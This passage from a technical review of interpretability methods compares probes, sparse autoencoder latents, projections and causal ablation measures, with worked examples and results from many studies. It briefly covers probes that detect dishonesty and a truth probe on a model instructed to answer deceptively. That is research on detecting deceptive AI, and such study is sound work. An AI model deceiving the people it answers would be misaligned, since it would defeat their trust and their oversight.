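With 1–10 positive examples, using all available negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50–150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 with few positives but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

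The type of probe mattered more when Tyagi and Heimersheim added spam written by GPT-4o mini. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many positive examples, cosine probes got much worse while SAE probes kept improving. The researchers suggest that repetitive synthetic emails skew the class averages.

Mean-difference probes have done well in other studies, particularly on unfamiliar data. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, they lost slightly less AUROC than logistic probes when the writing style changed, and their AUROC was 0.070 higher on clinical notes, the hardest style. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes based on mean shifts caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 50.7% for logistic probes. Logistic regression can exploit more of the training data's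 quirks, which may be why it transfers less well.

The evidence on SAE-based probes is mostly negative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those. They also simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where a dictionary of ready-made concepts should help most.

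They also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not activate at all on the French phrase. In one test, a different latent did better than logistic regression on sentences that a grammar dataset had mislabelled, perhaps because the latent was learned without the wrong labels.

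Comparisons like these depend heavily on the baseline. SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they took each latent's maximum over all tokens. The higher figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that a study more favourable to SAEs compared SAE classifiers with last-token baselines. They don't think this explains the whole disagreement, since the models, data and classifiers also differed.

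Poor dictionaries may be the cause here too. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that probes did no better on SAE activations than on raw representations, but did better on sparse codes computed with the true dictionary.

### What labels provide

An advantage of probes is that their target is defined in advance, so a researcher can count a probe's mistakes on new labelled texts and estimate how often its alarms will be false. Suppose a baseball probe catches 80% of baseball texts and wrongly flags 2% of others. In a set of 10,000 texts that includes 100 about baseball, it will flag 80 baseball texts and 198 others, so about 71% of its alarms will be false. A researcher can do the same calculation for a projection or a latent, but only once texts have been labelled and a cutoff chosen. An SAE latent named from its strongest examples has no agreed set of texts on which it should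 be active.

A probe can still match its labels for the wrong reason. Sadhu and colleagues gave several detectors a written rule and a scenario that might violate it. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another did not change their accuracy. On the main dataset, a model given only which words appeared scored 0.896, close to the projection's 0.952. The detectors seem to have learned which scenarios sound like violations, and their error count was low because this shortcut also worked on the test set. Counting errors is therefore most informative on examples where the concept and its likely substitutes would give different labels, such as the same scenario under a rule that permits it.

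### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the task by itself, with the representation supplying little more than the identity of each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check this and applies it to probes that label words by part of speech. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since these labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

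| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe and much better at memorizing, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that the representation contains richer information. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

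*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for differing from the real task, since a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, while in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective method in the study, but a separate test suggested the opposite. Selectivity is best used as a warning about memorization, not as a way to rank all probes.

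Later researchers have adapted the controls to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a representation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among representations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

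### Information the model does not use

A selective probe shows that the information is in the representation, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe on BERT's representations, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

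| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could easily detect phrase boundaries, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information made its predictions much worse. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt BERT's predictions, though six is a small sample. The phrase-boundary result also comes from inputs where BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage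 point, so BERT may use them to some extent.

The same gap appears within a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 11–14% of the top latents appeared on both lists. Removing these shared latents flipped 13–27% of the answers, while removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. Yet the latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed its reading far more than the shared ones did, so a researcher who looked only at the probe would have judged the less influential group to be the important one.

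In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied models that close nested brackets in the right order, a task with a known solution. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions the probes found barely affected the models. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Edits inside the attention mechanism suggested that the models may still use the depth information to find the matching bracket, so removing information in one place can miss a use elsewhere.

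A network may use a feature even if a probe for it has low accuracy. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. The middle-layer representations of the objects influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could read the count clearly from the final-layer representations of the objects, which had no influence on the answer.

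## Measuring a feature's causal effect

A researcher can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature's contribution to a representation, running the remaining layers and checking the output. The *causal effect* is the resulting change in a chosen output F, such as the model's score for "pitcher" as the next word:

effect = F(edited x) − F(x)

If removing the baseball feature lowers that score by 2, the effect of the removal is −2. Projections, cosines, SAE activations and probe outputs depend only on the representation, while the effect also depends on how later layers process it. The effect also varies with the edit and the chosen output, so one feature can have different effects on the same text.

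### Removing or replacing a feature

Four edits are common:

| Edit | Edited representation |
|---|---|
| Remove a latent's contribution | x − h·d |
| Project out the whole direction | x − (d·x)d |
| Replace the activation with its average (mean ablation) | x + (h̄ − h)d |
| Replace the activation with its value on another text (patching) | x + (h′ − h)d |

Here d has length one, h is the latent's activation on this text, h̄ is its average over many texts, and h′ is its activation on the other text. The effect of removing a latent is F(x − h·d) − F(x). Suvorikova and colleagues also use this difference to compare latents. An *ablation* is an edit that removes or neutralizes a feature.

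Removing a latent and projecting out its direction give different results when features overlap. In the earlier example with overlapping baseball and cricket directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the coefficients are 2 and 5, so x = (5, 4). Removing a baseball latent with an activation of 2 leaves (3, 4), which is the cricket part. Projecting out the baseball direction leaves (0, 4), which also deletes 3 units that came from cricket. But projection still removes the feature when the latent is wrongly inactive, for instance because of absorption, whereas removing an inactive latent changes nothing.

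In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two matched inputs, such as the same sentence with different names, and copies a whole representation or one component's output from one run into the other. This often replaces much more than one feature, and the effect comes from everything that differs between the two vectors. Replacing only the amount along d tests that direction alone.

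SAEs reconstruct x imperfectly, so comparing the original x with a reconstruction that lacks one latent would mix the latent's effect with that of the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without it. Another solution is to subtract h·d from the original x, which leaves the reconstruction error in both runs.

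### Estimating effects from gradients

Measuring an ablation exactly takes a separate run of the model for each latent. A cheaper method uses the *gradient* ∇F(x), which lists how fast F changes as each entry of x changes. One backward pass through the model computes the whole gradient, and its dot product with d is the slope of F along the feature direction. For a small contribution,

F(x − h·d) − F(x) ≈ −h × (d·∇F(x))

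The same gradient gives an estimate for every latent in the dictionary. Researchers call this method of estimating the effect of patching *attribution patching*.

The estimate assumes that the slope of F stays constant during the edit. Suppose F = s², where s is the feature's strength, and s is 3. The slope is 6, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is 6 × (−3) = −18, but the true effect is −9. Most of the error usually comes from the curvature of F. In this example all of it does, since half the curvature times the squared size of the edit is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, which equals the size of the error.

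Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn this into a reliability score by dividing the curvature term by the size of the estimate. The score is 9/18 = 0.5 in this example, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the curvature term takes one extra backward pass. Most of the relevant curvature comes from the layers after the edited neuron, so the curvature of the neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had almost no correlation, and correcting with the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting at each one reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

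### Sensitivity and total effect

The slope d·∇F(x) is a *sensitivity*, meaning the effect per unit of the feature. The total effect also depends on how much of the feature is present. A feature with an activation of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 5 contributes about 0.5 to the output, while one with an activation of 6 and a sensitivity of 0.1 contributes about 0.6. An absent feature can still have a high sensitivity, since adding it would change the output even though there is nothing to remove.

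Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept. To test whether an image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, a researcher trains a linear probe to tell striped images from random ones and uses its weight vector as the stripes direction. The researcher then computes the slope of the zebra score along this direction for many zebra images. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive slope. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step along the stripes direction would raise the zebra score for 90% of the images. The TCAV score doesn't measure how striped the images are or how much the zebra score would rise.

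A latent's activation and the output's sensitivity to it have to be measured on the same text before they are multiplied. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 in one text out of ten and 0 in the rest, and the output's slope along its direction is 1 in that text and 0 in the rest. Removing the latent lowers the output by 1 on average. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives only 0.1. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that the difference between the average product and the product of the averages was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the latents they tested.

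### Saturation and redundancy

A feature can have zero sensitivity and a large total effect. Suppose the output is F = min(s, 1) and s is 3. Small changes to s leave F at 1, so the slope is zero, but removing the feature by setting s to 0 lowers F from 1 to 0. The feature has *saturated* the output. A correction for curvature doesn't help, because the curvature at s = 3 is also zero. To find the total effect, the researcher has to remove the feature and measure the change in F, or measure the slope at several points between 3 and 0.

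Saturation can also hide the effect of adding a feature. In a toy-model test from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the code pushed a feature in the wrong direction, into a region where the output function turns negative values into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

With several features, the effects of separate removals may not add up to the effect of removing them all. The following table shows three ways an output could depend on two features that both have a strength of 1:

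| Output F | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ + s₂ | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| max(s₁, s₂) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min(s₁, s₂) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the output is the maximum of the two features, removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the same output. When it is the minimum, the output requires both features, so adding up their separate effects counts the same loss twice. Gradients can also exaggerate the effect of a redundant feature. If s₁ rises to 1.01, the slope of the maximum along the first feature is 1, so the estimated effect of removing it is −1.01. The true effect is only −0.01, because the second feature keeps the output from falling further.

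In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found this kind of redundancy among three nearly perpendicular SAE features. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. Suppressing three features is also a bigger edit than suppressing one, so a joint test needs a control edit of similar size.

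Redundancy may also depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed latents that each respond to a single word and its variants, then ranked all words by how strongly the edited representation pointed towards them. For 96–98% of latents in the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the latent's word stayed close to its original rank, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. The figure was 62–71% for GemmaScope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, but 91% on Gemma 3 1B. The two SAE families were trained on different language models, so differences between the models could also contribute to the gap.

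### Choices that change the answer

**The output.** A language model's score for a possible next token is also called a logit. As with probes, the same change in a logit changes the probability less when the probability is already close to 0 or 1, so a feature with a constant effect on the logit can have a varying effect on the probability. The measured effect also depends on the layer at which one measures it. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues found that removing latents in late layers changed the final logits 13–30 times as much as removing latents in early layers. Early removals caused more total disruption in later layers, partly because there were more of those layers to disrupt.

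The measured effect of an edit depends on the baseline value that replaces the feature's activation. If a latent's activation is 5 and its average is 4, removing it subtracts 5 units but mean ablation subtracts only 1. Removal therefore tests the feature's whole contribution, while mean ablation tests only the effect of its difference from the average. If the output is F = min(s, 1), with s = 3 and an average s of 2, removal lowers the output by 1 while mean ablation has no effect. Patching similarly depends on the text that supplies the replacement value. If both texts are equally about baseball, patching the baseball feature doesn't show whether the model uses it. For latents that are almost always inactive, the average is close to zero, so the choice between removal and mean ablation matters little.

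The measured effect of a direction can depend on which token it is added to. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They estimated how much adding a "green" direction at each token would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. The final token had the most influence on the output overall, but adding the direction at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times as large an effect on that probability. Someone who edited only the final token would have underestimated the direction's effect.

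**The edited representation may be unrealistic.** Removing the "baseball" feature from the representation of a sentence about a shortstop leaves a combination of features that the model may never produce, and later layers may react to that combination instead of to the missing feature. Mean ablation and patching keep the feature's amount within its usual range, but the combination can still be unnatural. Guo and colleagues found that their steering edits lay almost entirely outside the span of the observed representations. This is weak evidence that the edits were unrealistic, because each group had at most 11 prompts, whose representations can span only 10 dimensions around their average. Unusual representations can also be informative. *MoRFI* (2026) adjusted latents to undo a change between two versions of a model, and the best adjustments improved accuracy even though they pushed the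 latents well beyond their levels in either version. Random edits of the same size are a useful control, as in the earlier word-prediction tests on BERT.

### How well activation predicts effect

Guo and colleagues tested whether activation patterns could predict causal effects in four language models. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", they used a statistical method to rank latents by how closely their activations were related to the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large.

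They picked this example after seeing the results, but gradients also did better in the wider tests. For each latent, they fitted a linear probe that predicted the answer's log-probability from the projection at the final token, and used the probe's slope to predict the effect of removing the latent. Among removals that changed the output, the probes predicted the right sign in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradient estimates. This doesn't mean the probes were systematically backwards, because the count treats a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that reads only the final token predicts zero for any latent that is active only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

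The probes also predicted the size of effects poorly. For latents chosen for their steep probe slopes, the median slope was more than 100 times the actual effect per unit of a small edit. Gradient estimates matched the effects of small edits almost exactly, and usually had the right sign for edits as large as the latent's highest observed activation. For edits five times that size, most gradient estimates were off by more than half.

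More data from natural text wouldn't necessarily fix the probes. Suppose two entries of x are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. You can't determine from natural activations and outputs which entry affects the output, because the two never differ. Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Without further assumptions about the model, it applies to any score computed only from natural activations and outputs, including correlations and differences in average activation. You can distinguish the two entries by their gradients, because the gradient is calculated from the model's computation.

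Other studies have also found that activation doesn't reliably predict effect. *MoRFI* compared the latents it selected with those ranked highest by difference in average activation between the two model versions. The lists overlapped by only 18–41%, and most of the top latents that appeared only in the activation ranking did not improve accuracy. Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-word latent lowered that word's logit more than removing other latents with similar activations did, and the difference was statistically significant in 178 of 208 layers.

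### Whether a latent has the same effect everywhere

Hoang and colleagues studied whether a latent affects the output in the same way in different contexts. They removed the latent from up to 64 contexts in Gemma 2 2B and each time recorded the change in the logits, a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary. If the latent always changes the output in the same way, these vectors have cosine similarities close to 1.

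One study compared two kinds of latent. "Value-like" latents carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and "pointer-like" latents help with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Across three SAEs, only 3 of 239 pointer-like cases had one consistent direction of effect. Among value-like latents with enough data, the counts for the three SAEs were 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750. Another 14–36% of value-like latents had effects that varied mostly within a few dimensions.

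A latent can be important even if the direction of its effect varies between prompts. For example, a latent that helps copy words should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In one SAE, removing nine pointer-like latents together reduced accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

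The test is strict because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. A latent for France might reliably raise the logit for "France" while its effects on thousands of other tokens vary. The study also covered only one layer of one model. Its results are good evidence against assuming that a latent has one fixed effect on the whole output, but weaker evidence about its effect on any single token's logit.

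Shafran and Geva explain part of the variation by splitting the effect of a small edit into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

*Capacity* is how much the edit changes the logits overall. *Responsiveness* is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability of words that express the concept, so it is low when those words are very unlikely or almost certain. *Alignment* is the correlation between the logit changes and the concept's words. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, compared with cases where all three factors were high. Low alignment could make an edit suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

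The best-aligned direction also changed with the context. For one concept, the best directions in different texts were almost perpendicular in early layers, and their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in later layers in most models. Directions tuned to a single text will vary more than directions averaged over many texts, so these numbers probably overstate how unreliable an ordinary feature direction is.

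### Predicting effects from the weights

Researchers can estimate some effects without running the model on any text. Ignoring the final rescaling, a latent's contribution h·d directly changes a token's logit by h × (u·d), where u is the weight vector that scores that token. The dot product u·d measures the logit's sensitivity to h, excluding any effects through later layers. Related output scores can help researchers choose latents for steering.

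In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used this calculation to look for latents that directly predict a coherent group of tokens. A latent passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. The share of latents that passed was 24.0% and 25.6% in two Gemma 2 models and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

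These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer in each model. Moving them from the 25th percentile to the 75th reduced the share from about 50% to 10% in the Gemma models. The pattern across layers was more stable. In Llama, almost no latents passed in the first layers and over half did in the last. In Gemma, the share was high at both ends and low in the middle. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to predict them, so some of its early latents may pass because they respond to a word.

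To check these predictions, Liu and Deng removed latents that had passed, using the prompts that activated each one most. This changed the logit of the latent's top token by a median of 0.8–7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing a failed latent with a decoder vector of similar length changed the same logit by 0.02–0.13. The comparison favours the latents that passed, because it uses their top tokens and strongest prompts, while the failed latents only had to be active on those prompts. But removing the latents that passed also changed the model's predictions more across the whole vocabulary, so the choice of token doesn't explain the entire gap.

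The three-quarters of latents that fail the test can still affect the model in other ways. Liu and Deng also looked for latents that influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing these latents changed the relevant attention far more than removing latents of similar length did, with median ratios of at least 9.

### Whether effect measures activity at all

One objection to using causal effect as a measure of activation is that it measures a feature's importance rather than how strongly the feature is active. For example, a sentence may be clearly about baseball, but if the next word would be "the" for any sport, removing the baseball feature doesn't change the prediction. If F = max(s₁, s₂) and the two features are equally strong, removing either one has no effect, although both are active. If F = min(s, 1), removing a feature has the same effect whether its strength is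 1 or 3.

Defenders of the causal measure can reply that a model does not, in any useful sense, represent a feature it never uses. Probes can detect properties that a model seems to barely use, such as phrase boundaries in BERT. If no later layer responds to a property, its presence in x reflects the data and the probe, and has little to do with how the model works.

The reply is convincing for a feature that has no effect on any output in any text, but much weaker for one that has no effect on one output in one text. Shafran and Geva found that a model's predictions in a given context were sensitive mainly to a small set of directions (a median of 23–47, about 1% of the dimensions), and that this set changed with the context. If a feature counted as active only when it had an effect, "baseball" could be active at one word and inactive at the next while its coefficient stayed the same. It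 makes more sense to use effects across many texts and outputs to establish that a model uses a feature, and then use a projection or an SAE to measure how active the feature is in a particular text.

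## Running the measures side by side

The five measures are easiest to compare on an example where we know how much of each feature the input contains. We use the earlier baseball and cricket directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with no offset. Input A contains only one unit of baseball, so x = (1, 0). Input B contains five units of cricket and no baseball, so x = (3, 4). The baseball latent again has the encoder vector w = (1, −0.75), whose dot product with d₂ is zero. The probe uses the same vector and outputs sigmoid(4w·x − 2). For the causal effects, we assume the model's output is one entry of x.

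| Measure of baseball | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficient | 1 | 0 |
| Projection | 1 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.6 |
| SAE activation | 1 | 0 |
| Probe output | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Drop in the output after removing the latent's contribution, if the output is the first entry | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in the output after projecting out d₁, if the output is the first entry | 1 | 3 |
| Drop in the output after either edit, if the output is the second entry | 0 | 0 |

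Projection ranks the two inputs the wrong way round, because interference from cricket adds 5 × 0.6 = 3 to B's score.

Cosine similarity correctly ranks A above B, but it doesn't remove the interference. For B, it divides the misleading 3 by the norm of 5. The result, 0.6, is the overlap between the two directions, so any amount of cricket on its own would give the same score. An input C with one unit of baseball and five of cricket, x = (4, 4), has a cosine of 0.71. This is much closer to B's 0.6 than to A's 1, although A and C contain the same amount of baseball. The SAE activation is correct for all three inputs.

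The probe uses the same vector as the latent, so it ranks the inputs in the same order, but its output is a confidence rather than an amount. Input B contains no baseball, and the probe's output of 0.12 for it comes from the constant −2.

The two causal edits disagree on input B because projecting out d₁ also deletes the 3 units that came from cricket. The drop of 3 is an effect of the direction d₁, but not of baseball. If the output is instead the second entry of x, neither edit changes it. Input A contains a unit of baseball, but this output doesn't depend on it.

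Editing along the encoder vector w would also give a wrong answer. Subtracting w from input A leaves (0, 0.75), which changes the second entry by 0.75 and makes the output appear to use baseball. The encoder vector is suitable for reading the feature, but an edit should use d₁.

### From a disagreement to its cause

Nobody knows the true coefficients in a real model, but how the measures disagree can narrow down the cause. The measurements have to come from the same layer and token. This is easy to get wrong with SAEs, because researchers usually remove a latent at the token where it is most active, and that token depends on the SAE.

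Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights. Any two SAEs agreed on the most active token for only 13.9% of latents. When each SAE was measured at its own preferred tokens, disagreements between SAEs about particular latents made up 7.6% of the variance in the measured effects. When the SAEs were measured at the same tokens, this fell to about zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. Noël recommends leaving out special tokens, such as the marker that starts a text. Including that marker lowered a published SAE's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5.

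A few labelled texts help too, because the measures alone often can't settle whether the feature is present. With those in hand, the main patterns are:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Projection and cosine rank the inputs differently | Length | Compare inputs with similar norms. If false positives remain, interference also contributes. |
| The projection is high, but the label, latent and probe all indicate that the feature is absent | Interference | Subtract the other active latents' contributions and project again. Little should remain. |
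| The label indicates that the feature is present, but the latent is zero and its pre-activation is just below the cutoff | Threshold | Lower the cutoff, or raise k in a TopK SAE. The latent should become active. |
| The label and projection indicate that the feature is present, but the pre-activation is unusually low and a more specific latent is active | Absorption | Remove the specific latent's contribution, with and without its part along d. The part along d should account for the effect on outputs that depend on the feature. |
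| All the readings are high, but removal has no effect, alone or together with related features | Unused information | Try other outputs, tokens and texts. The effect should stay near zero. |
| All the readings are high and removal alone has little effect, but joint removal has a large one | Redundancy | Remove the suspected substitutes first. The feature's own effect should grow. |

Length and interference often occur together. Shrinking input B to a norm of 1 lowers its baseball projection from 3 to 0.6, so most of the false reading comes from length. The remaining 0.6 is interference, which rescaling cannot remove.

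Interference and absorption are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the projection is high, the latent is zero and another latent is active. Subtracting the other latent's contribution doesn't distinguish them, because the projection falls to zero or near it either way. For input B, subtracting five units of cricket correctly removes the interference. But if a latent for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, subtracting its contribution removes the feature itself. A label for whether the input has the feature does distinguish them, since "short" starts with S and an article on cricket is not about baseball.

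Comparing the latent's pre-activation with its value on other texts that have a similar projection can distinguish a threshold failure from absorption. In a threshold failure, the feature is weak, so the projection and the pre-activation are both low. In the earlier model of absorption, the "starts with S" projection stays at 1 when the "short" feature is present, but full absorption lowers the pre-activation from 1 to 0. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a normal pre-activation can also be inactive because k other latents have higher pre-activations.

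A latent can also be zero on inputs that contain a feature because it represents another feature stored in the opposite direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes this in a toy model with 22 well-represented features. In a well-trained SAE, every feature had a latent whose decoder vector matched its direction, ignoring sign, with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of these latents had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 but were never active on 500 inputs that contained the matching feature. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Since activations can't be negative, each latent responded to only one feature in its pair.

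These latents were useless for detecting the missing features but still good for adding them to the representation. Subtracting the decoder vector raised the missing feature's output 203–310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. A quick check is to measure how often a latent is active on inputs known to contain the feature, and to look at the sign of the match. In a small test on GPT-2 Small, seven of 83 latents passed a looser cosine cutoff of 0.5 for their concepts, and one of the seven was never active when its concept was present.

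### Unused or redundant

A redundant feature can look unused until the researcher also removes another feature. In the earlier max(s₁, s₂) example, removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. If the network ignored one of the features, removing it would have no effect even after the other was removed.

Gong, Lu and colleagues turned this into a search method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). They studied how GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, help write the correct name. Removing all three changed the model's preference for that name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate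 effects.

Gong and colleagues proved that a backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model, so scores that use only those three quantities can't always separate them. Their method ranks components by how much their effect grows once the main heads are removed. It identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, as a control, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The growth therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was disrupted. The experiments used whole heads, but the same test works for features.

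An ablation may have a small effect even if no backup holds a spare copy of the information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from heads that already oppose the prediction in the intact model. If they oppose it less after the main heads are removed, the net effect is small.

A related puzzle arises when a probe predicts a large effect and the edit produces a small one. Guo and colleagues split this gap exactly into three parts:

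- The output may be curved, so the slope that a probe fits across many prompts differs from the model's average local slope.
- The probe may credit the feature with the effects of other things that vary along with it, including representations at other tokens.
- The size of the edit and the output's sensitivity to it may vary together across prompts. This part is zero for an edit of fixed size.

For the selected latents, the part from curvature and the part from other variables were each typically 40–90% as large as the probe's slope, so neither alone explains the gap. Computing all three parts takes one backward pass per prompt.

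### Controls

Pushing a representation far enough in almost any direction changes the output, so a measured effect needs to be compared with the effect of random edits. For this comparison, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, each scaled to the length of the feature vector and kept fixed across conditions, and subtracts their effects from the feature vector's effect for each prompt pair.

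Random edits can have noticeable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by −6.6 and −7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The probe's direction differed from the random one by 18–34 points, so the main result held, but a shift of only 7 points would have been weak evidence. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random edits moved some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. Several random vectors are needed, because any single one may have an unusual effect.

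*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One extracts a direction from the same examples with their labels shuffled, which tests whether the extraction procedure alone produces an effect. The other uses random directions that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on held-out prompts, while the effects of all the controls were near zero.

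Edits of different sizes are another source of error, and correcting for size can reverse a result. Noël compared rarely active latents from a trained SAE with latents from a random dictionary that were active about as often. The trained latents typically had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but after dividing each effect by the length of its edit, the ratio became 1.69. Both ratios are meaningful, since the raw effect includes how strongly a latent is active and the corrected effect is closer to a sensitivity. Claiming that one direction matters more than another requires the corrected effect or edits of equal length.

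Held-out data matter whenever researchers pick features by their scores. In the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing latents that ranked highly for both the probe and the model flipped at least twice as many answers as removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe. When they ranked the latents on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap was much narrower: removing the two groups flipped 12.2% and 8.5% of answers, respectively. The model still always answered "True" or "False" after the main edits, so the flips were not a side effect of broken output.

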